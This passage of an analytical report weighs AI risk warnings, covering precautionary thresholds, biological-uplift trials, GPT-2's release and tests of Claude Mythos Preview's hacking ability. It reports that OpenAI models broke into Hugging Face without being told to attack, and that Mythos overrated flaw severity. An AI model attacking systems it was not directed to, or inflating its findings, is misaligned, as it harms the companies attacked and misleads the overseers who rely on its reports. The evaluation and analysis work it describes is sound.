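The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $1 billion for Anthropic. If Anthropic hid an incident and had a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $200,000 in California and $210 million in the EU. If hiding the incident protected $100 million in sales, the California fine alone would not deter the company, but the lawsuits that investors could bring after reading a regulator's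 file might.

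## Warning before the evidence is conclusive

A precautionary warning comes before there is proof of danger, whereas incident-reporting laws apply once something has gone wrong. Waiting for proof would make the warning more reliable, but the harm may come first. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for when to warn.

### The threshold rule

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability that the loss will occur without it. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution, and therefore a warning that leads to it, is worthwhile if:

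p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a hospital can spend £1 million on a repair that would prevent a £50 million loss. The repair breaks even at a 2% risk, which is the threshold for warning. If 50 hospitals each face that risk and all make the repair, they spend £50 million and prevent, on average, one £50 million loss. So even if a sender who warns at the threshold always estimates the risk correctly, an average of 49 in every 50 warnings will go to hospitals that would have had no loss without the repair. At a 4% risk, the same is true of 24 in every 25 warnings, yet the repairs save on average twice what they cost.

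L is only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the repair works half the time, L falls from £50 million to £25 million and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. C is the full cost of acting, including staff time and cancelled operations. The rule compares only average costs and losses, so a hospital that a £50 million loss would bankrupt should act at a probability below 2%.

Scoring warnings by whether harm followed would give this sender 1 out of 50 and reward a sender who kept quiet until the danger was obvious. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that shows how much can be lost by waiting. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised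 salting whenever that chance reached a certain level, which differed between groups. The table shows what would happen to someone who always followed the advice over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing.

| Chance of frost at which the aid advises salting | Nights it advises salting | Share that are false alarms | Freezing nights it misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
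| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The 40% setting has the lowest rate of false alarms and costs the most. The best setting is wrong nearly two times in three.

A fairer score compares the probabilities a sender states with how often harm follows. If a sender says 2% each time, harm should follow about one warning in 50. Checking this takes a long record, because even if the 2% is correct, there is a 36% chance that no harm will follow any of 50 warnings, and that chance falls below 5% only after about 150. AI developers have issued far fewer comparable warnings than that, so for now a receiver has to judge the reasons for the estimate. A single disaster would not show that the 2% was correct either, since the right figure might have been 40%.

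### Biological weapons and the precautions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company's safety policy required these safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that level of capability, so Anthropic had to act even without conclusive evidence that a model had reached it.

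Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, and that it might later remove or adjust them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

Most of the tests behind this decision were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A low score on one shows that a model is safely below the threshold, but a high score leaves open whether the model has crossed it. Rule-in evaluations, which would show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run because they usually need human participants. The main results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed.

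| Test | Lines Anthropic set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to obtain a biological weapon, with or without AI | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without AI, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| AI works through two long virology tasks | Below 0.50 rules the danger out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| AI answers 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 |
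| AI answers virology questions that include images | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above it, as an older Claude model already was |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Every participant made errors that counted as critical failures. The ratio between the two averages, 2.53, was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

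In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers. They could not tell where Anthropic's limits came from. A limit of five times the internet-only score of 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking the precaution.

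The threshold rule explains how both conclusions can be right, since evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a model can still justify filters. Suppose filters cost $50 million a year and a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. The filters are then worthwhile if they lower the year's chance of a successful attack by more than 1 in 20,000. Withdrawing the model might cost $50 billion, and would have to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points.

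This reasoning is easy to abuse. If the imagined loss is large enough, an almost zero probability can justify nearly any precaution, and nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 20,000 for an attack that has never happened. Someone who receives a warning can more easily check what burdens the precaution imposes and whether it would work. Anthropic said that its filters needed only moderate extra computing power but might sometimes block legitimate questions, a burden that falls partly on biologists.

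OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

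OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also reports mixed evidence. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks, gave the model ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions that o3 usually failed. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also said that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices, so the experts' findings supported the warning less strongly than their general enthusiasm suggests.

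In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* used nearly the same sentence about a different model. Repeating a precaution is sensible if the newer model is at least as capable, but readers cannot tell from the repeated wording whether the danger has grown. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 0.1% or 60%. Whether a developer can rule out a danger also depends on how good its tests are, and a developer with poor tests can never rule anything out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial measuring how much AI helps people with such a task.

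### Laboratory trials with novices

A written plan does not guarantee a working experiment. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some of whom could use Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude made no visible difference. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, but the procedures were fairly basic. Anthropic then helped pay for a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

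That study appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. The people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

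The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who succeeded with AI also tended to do so sooner.

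So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

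The models had beaten experts on written tests but gave participants little help. One reason may be that, on one task, they often gave wrong answers that a novice could not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some confidence in AI, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

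The trial makes it unlikely that these models more than doubled or tripled a novice's chances on such tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on precautions without this result, so it does not show that they were wrong to take them. Experts and skilled forecasters also expected a larger effect, predicting in a companion survey success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in it falls well short of making a weapon. But someone determined to cause harm might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

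Paying for a test that could undermine one's own warning is some evidence of sincerity, but not strong evidence in this case, because a reassuring result would also have suited companies that want to sell their models. The Frontier Model Forum and the other funder each had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but according to Hong and colleagues they had no authority over the design.

Anthropic has moved from precautionary warnings to warnings about what its models can probably do. In 2025 it said only that it could not rule out that its model had crossed the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this newer model had probably crossed the threshold, although Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic's share prospectus made a similar admission.

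A trial of mid-2025 models cannot refute a claim about models released a year later, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative. If wrong answers held novices back in 2025, newer models that make fewer mistakes should help them noticeably more. If novices mainly lacked manual skill, written test scores should keep rising while success in the laboratory hardly changes.

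### GPT-2: false alarm or rehearsal?

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the best-known precautionary warning in AI and the oldest whose outcome we can judge. When OpenAI announced the text generator in February 2019, it published only a small version, saying it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

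People who call this a false alarm point out that the feared wave of fake text never came, and that withholding the model won OpenAI publicity while making its claims harder to check. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model. Anyone could use it for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no surge of misuse followed. This supports the critics' view, because it suggests there was little immediate danger for OpenAI to avert. But the copy was less famous than the original, and two months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

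Those who defend the decision call it a useful rehearsal. Delaying a research model by nine months did little harm, and it gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. It also let a developer practise releasing a model in stages before the risks were greater. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common after later models made fluent text cheap to produce, so OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of misuse but expected it from too early a model.

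Both sides can be right, because a fire drill can be useful when there is no fire. But the sender of a warning loses less trust if they say it is a rehearsal. OpenAI partly did this by using the word "experiment", but its talk of malicious uses encouraged people to take the warning as a prediction.

### What repeated false alarms do to trust

Too few AI warnings have been issued to measure whether false alarms make people ignore later ones, but American forecasters have issued thousands of tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared places with different false alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate, a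 typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29% and expected injuries by between 14% and 32%.

They also found that giving people more notice prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. Forecasters therefore needed better forecasts to reduce casualties, because warning more or less readily would not be enough.

In Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of tornado warnings were false, a forecaster named Spann had "no doubt" that the high false-alarm rate killed people in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where a faulty siren has repeatedly warned of a dam failure. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that nobody else is coming. These anecdotes are weak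 evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The broken siren also differs from an honest forecast because it sounds whether or not there is any danger.

Later surveys found weaker effects. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four surveys with about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter or other protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Lim and colleagues also describe a survey of 804 people by Trainor and others, in which a county's actual rate did not predict what residents thought the rate was, but did predict how they responded.

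The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but could not observe why people died, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that their analysis missed. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they had done. Nearly all the false alarm rates in their data were also very high, averaging 87% to 88%, so the effect of a lower rate is hard to see. False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings somewhat, but they do not make people ignore warnings altogether.

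The road-salting experiment tested two ways of keeping that response. The first was to warn less often. When the aid advised salting at a 30% chance of frost instead of 20%, participants did not trust it or follow its advice significantly more. The second was to state the chance of frost along with the advice. This made participants more likely to follow the advice and lowered the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, compared with a best possible $920. Their trust also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that a forecaster gains more by stating the odds than by warning less often.

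None of this research covers warnings as unreliable as a precautionary alarm at the 2% threshold, which would be false 98% of the time. The false alarm rates in the salting experiment ranged from 53% to 68%. People also face tornado warnings every year and can see the weather for themselves, whereas an AI warning may concern something that has never happened.

A sender can still include lost trust in the calculation. In the hospital example, suppose each false alarm makes people ignore some later warnings, and this does harm equivalent to £0.5 million. The threshold for warning then rises from 2% to about 3%, which is still so low that nearly all warnings issued near it will be false alarms.

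### Why an averted harm looks like a false alarm

Forecasters can check whether a tornado touched down after a warning, because taking shelter does not stop it. But many AI precautions are meant to stop the harm itself. If a filter prevents someone from building a weapon, the public sees the same thing as if nobody had tried to build one.

The better a precaution works, the less people can learn about whether a danger was real from the absence of harm. Suppose a danger is real in 10 cases out of 100, and always causes harm unless someone takes a precaution that works 90% of the time. If people take the precaution in every case, harm occurs in one case and not in the other 99. In nine of those 99, the danger was real and the precaution prevented the harm. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 10% should therefore still put it at about 9% after seeing no harm. If nobody had taken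 the precaution, the absence of harm would have shown that the danger was not real.

This makes it easy for critics to call every successful warning a false alarm, and just as easy for senders to call every false alarm a success. Other evidence can sometimes separate the two:

- Places without the precaution. The copied GPT-2 model is one example. Another is the PHP flaws of October 2026, where attackers left most of the unrepaired servers alone.
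- Attempts that the precaution stopped. A filter that blocks requests from someone trying to make a weapon is evidence of a real threat, although many blocked requests will come from students and researchers.
- Controlled tests of the danger with the precaution switched off, as in the laboratory trial with novices.

A sender can protect its reputation by deciding in advance which evidence will count. An invented developer might write:

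> We think there is a 3% chance that, without filters, someone with no training would use this model to carry out a biological attack in the next two years. Our filters will wrongly block about 1 in 1,000 ordinary biology questions. By next June we will publish what the filters caught and the results of a laboratory trial measuring how much the model helps novices. If it helps them little, we will loosen the filters.

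If nothing happens, this developer will not have made a false prediction, because it said that probably nothing would happen. Readers can also hold it to the date in June. The follow-up report should state whether the danger now seems never to have existed, seems to have been averted, or is still uncertain, and give the evidence.

Readers may do nothing if a warning states a low probability. In related salting experiments, people who saw the odds without advice salted too rarely when the chance of frost was just high enough to justify it. A warning that gives a 3% chance should therefore also explain why that is enough to act on.

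Anthropic's 2025 announcement met part of this standard. The company named the precaution, admitted that the model might not need it, and said it might remove the precaution after further tests. But it gave no probability and no date for reporting back, so nobody could hold it to a deadline.

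## A capability alarm checked against tests: Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can check a warning about hacking much faster than one about biological weapons, because they can let a model attack a simulated network. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at hacking. Over the next eight months, government testers, researchers, competitors and software maintainers gathered enough evidence to judge most of the company's claims.

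### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected less careful people to gain similar abilities before long, and warned that the consequences "could be severe".

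Anthropic's response was also called Project Glasswing. The company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

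Anthropic published little about the flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explained that more than 99% of them still had no fix, so the details would help attackers. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy they published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents that they kept secret. Nobody can check a hash until its document is released. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April, but this does not show that the flaw is serious.

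On the day of the announcement, outsiders could inspect only a few flaws that developers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. These examples are good evidence that the model could find flaws experts had missed, but they don't show how often it did so, because Anthropic had picked them from thousands. Anthropic said the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to use in an attack.

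### Finding flaws and building attacks

Anthropic's main claim covers two skills. The first is finding flaws, which are mistakes that could make a program misbehave. The second is working out how to use those flaws in an attack, for example to take control of a computer. An attacker needs both, while a defender mainly needs to find flaws and fix them.

Anthropic's best evidence on the day concerned Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks. Carlini and colleagues had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack part of the Firefox browser through flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

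As evidence that the model could find flaws, Anthropic reported how many it had found. Outside contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. All these figures came from Anthropic or from people it paid.

### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published independent results later in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

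Each puzzle tests only a few skills, so the institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Because it made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

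The model did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems along the way, so the failure shows little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI acknowledged the limits of these tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. The testers also told it to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In later AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a network with strong security controls.

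In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The increase on the 32-step attack could be luck, because two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. But no model had finished the industrial simulation before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

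### Two versions with one name

The difference between these versions caused much of the argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics could reasonably point out that OpenAI had launched an equally capable model and no disaster had followed.

In June, the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explained that an early version of Mythos Preview was indeed close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Glasswing partners received on April 7 was much stronger. Many of the tests first used to compare the models were also too easy to show much difference, because both models scored near the maximum. AISI's April results therefore understate the ability of the model that Anthropic was restricting.

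### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well models build attacks, into one score. The April 2026 version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Two of the tests behind this lead came out after the announcement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview built attacks that reached the test's highest level for 21 of them. The only other model to reach that level did so for two, with a custom setup. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With some security protections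 switched off and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

Anthropic supported the development of both tests and ran its own models on them, so neither test is fully independent. But academics led both projects, researchers from OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, and ExploitBench's creators verified Anthropic's results. A tenfold gap is also hard to attribute to favourable testing conditions, especially when AISI's simulations point the same way.

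### Why more flaws need not mean a better finder

Epoch AI could not reach an equally clear answer about finding flaws because no public test was hard enough, so it looked at Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public registry of software flaws. Serious flaws from 21 major software organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 2,500 in July, five times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. Across all organisations and severity levels, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows flaws rising from 5,923 in March to 17,223 in November.

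Either a better model or more searching with an old one would raise these numbers. If a model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of searching, a company that raises its budget from $10,000 to $50,000 might find 50 flaws instead of 10 with the same model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI launched a similar programme in May. Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

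Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the registry had already been growing steadily for years and that this growth sped up in October 2022. Still, the number of recorded flaws nearly tripled between March and November 2026, far faster than the earlier growth. AI probably explains much of the rise, but no one can tell from the counts how much is due to Mythos Preview.

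Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the effect of a newer model from that of a better search system. Rob Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, compared the monthly figures by eye in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when it was using Opus 4.6 with a new search system. Mythos Preview then helped it find 271 in April. This suggests that the search system and the newer model both made a large difference, unless Mozilla also searched much harder in April. Many of the flaws may have been minor. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) notes that only 3 of the 271 warranted entries in the CVE registry, although organisations differ in what they register.

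### How serious were the thousands of flaws?

On May 22, well within its 90-day deadline, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

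In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) studied Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months after the launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If that ratio holds for all 6,202 flaws and a tenth of them are not real, about 3,100 are serious. Anthropic's claim of thousands would still hold, but the model clearly overrates how severe flaws are.

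Garrity, who works for the security data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports while developers had fixed only 202 flaws. These counts are weak grounds for doubt, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than writing a fix, and another 2,096 reports had no outcome yet. Anthropic's inconsistent records are a better reason for doubt, since its dashboard listed 421 fixes.

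### One flaw in curl

The sceptics' favourite example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos Preview, but instead received a report from someone else who had run the model on curl's code. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that his team spent hours on the report's five "confirmed" security flaws and accepted one, of low severity. Of the rest, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

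Stenberg considers AI tools far better at finding flaws than older software, and several had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found.

Later events complicate that reading. In late May, curl was on course to have published 30 security flaws in 2026, and by November the project had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some may be in newer code, but the Mythos Preview scan missed dozens that other people and tools later found. This is evidence against a large advance in finding flaws, though a single scan of unknown cost is a weak test of what the model can do.

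Curl's maintainers saw the inflated ratings again in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 supposed security flaws. They accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The model behind the service is not disclosed.

### The sceptics and the defenders

The most widely cited challenge came from a competitor. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

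The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE had shown its models the relevant code and given them hints. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* said the models had raised false alarms in 12 of 18 cases. At that rate, a model searching 1,000 pieces of code with one real flaw would also flag about 666 harmless pieces, and a human would have to check every flagged piece.

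Fort replied that this was only a toy experiment, and that AISLE's full system had found unknown flaws in heavily tested software, including curl. Stenberg's account supports him, because AISLE's tool was one of those behind curl's earlier fixes. That account is better evidence than the experiment that made Fort's argument famous, but it is still about finding flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the*, AISLE's test and a second replication both left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building attacks.

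In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. One of his readers pointed out that he could not know this without the data Anthropic had not released.

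Wiblin makes the best opposing argument: people who need to protect their computers should care about what AI can do, regardless of how it compares with last month's model. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, the danger was spreading faster and called for a stronger response. This is a good reason to act on the warning, but it does not support the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap. Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%. He also regretted calling it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", since Anthropic had not shown that.

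In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say" but called Anthropic's restraint admirable. He argued that governments should oversee what companies release because the public could not tell justified alarm from advertising.

### Spread and real attacks

Anthropic's prediction that these abilities would spread has held up well. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. The AI Security Institute has since found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best models at hacking, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI. Nobody had told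 them to attack the company. The incident showed that AI could carry out such an attack on a real business and not just a simulated one.

There is less evidence of serious harm. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 126 of the Glasswing flaws had reached the CVE registry by late July and that attackers had used one of them. Attackers had used 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity judged the impact "real but modest". Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers in the first half of the year mostly used AI to improve methods they already had.

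These figures are weak evidence against the warning, because the restricted release may itself have prevented attacks.

### A verdict on each claim

| Claim | Public evidence on April 7 | Evidence that came later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is far better at building attacks than earlier models | Anthropic's Firefox comparison | AISI's simulations, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Epoch AI's review | Almost certainly true |
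| It is far better at finding flaws | A few fixed flaws and Anthropic's own counts | CVE counts, Firefox and curl | It is very good, but the size of the improvement is unclear |
| It had found thousands of serious flaws | Contractors' review of 198 reports, and hashes | Review of 1,752 flaws, and maintainers' ratings | Probably true, though the model overrates severity |
| Similar abilities would soon spread | Axios' report about OpenAI | GPT-5.5, the open-weight gap and the Hugging Face attack | True |
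| The consequences could be severe | Anthropic's reasoning and past cyberattacks | Few confirmed attacks using these flaws | Still open |

On April 7, a careful reader had good reason to believe that the model was dangerous, but had to rely on Anthropic's word for how far it exceeded its predecessors. AISI's first results came out later that month, and stronger evidence about building attacks followed in May and June.

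Restricting the model was a reasonable response to that ability, particularly because Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. The head start helped open-source software less than the company had hoped. By late May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. That is almost nine times what the company donated in April, when its announcement was mostly about finding flaws.

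## Warnings used as pressure on companies and rival countries

A government can act on a warning before outsiders have time to test it. On June 12, 2026, US officials told Anthropic that its newest models endangered national security, and the models were offline by that night. Judging such a case requires separating what the officials reported from what they threatened to do.

### Warnings and threats

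A warning is about a harm that the speaker does not control, as in "Hackers will use this model to rob banks," while a threat is about a harm that the speaker will impose, as in "Withdraw this model or we will ban it."

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, added the condition that a threat must commit the speaker to do something he would rather not do when the time comes. A regulator is making a threat if it would prefer to keep a model on sale but promises to ban it unless the company adds a filter. If it would ban the model anyway and tells the company so, it is only giving notice.

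The other side may doubt a threat because carrying it out would hurt the speaker too. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's advice to threaten "that he will act, not that he may act". Showing a reason to follow through also makes a threat more believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that some nations bluff, while others make sincere threats and then change their minds.

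One statement can both warn and threaten, as in "Foreign spies can get round this model's safeguards, so take it down by 2:30 or we will ban it." A company can believe the threat while rejecting the claim about spies. Suppose that withdrawing the model for two weeks would cost $50 million and a ban would cost $500 million. The company should comply if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 10%, whether or not the model is dangerous, so its compliance is not evidence of danger.

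Outsiders can look for five marks of pressure, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Mark | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The deadline is too short for anyone to check the claim | The harm may be hours away |
| The sender withholds the evidence | Publishing it could help attackers or expose a source |
| The demand is larger than the finding | The sender knows more, or has only blunt legal tools |
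| The sender singles out one target | That target may be the most dangerous |
| The sender gains if the receiver complies | People with a stake in something often notice its dangers first |

The first two marks are not independent, because a real emergency involving secret intelligence would produce both. Finding both is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

### June 11 and 12, hour by hour

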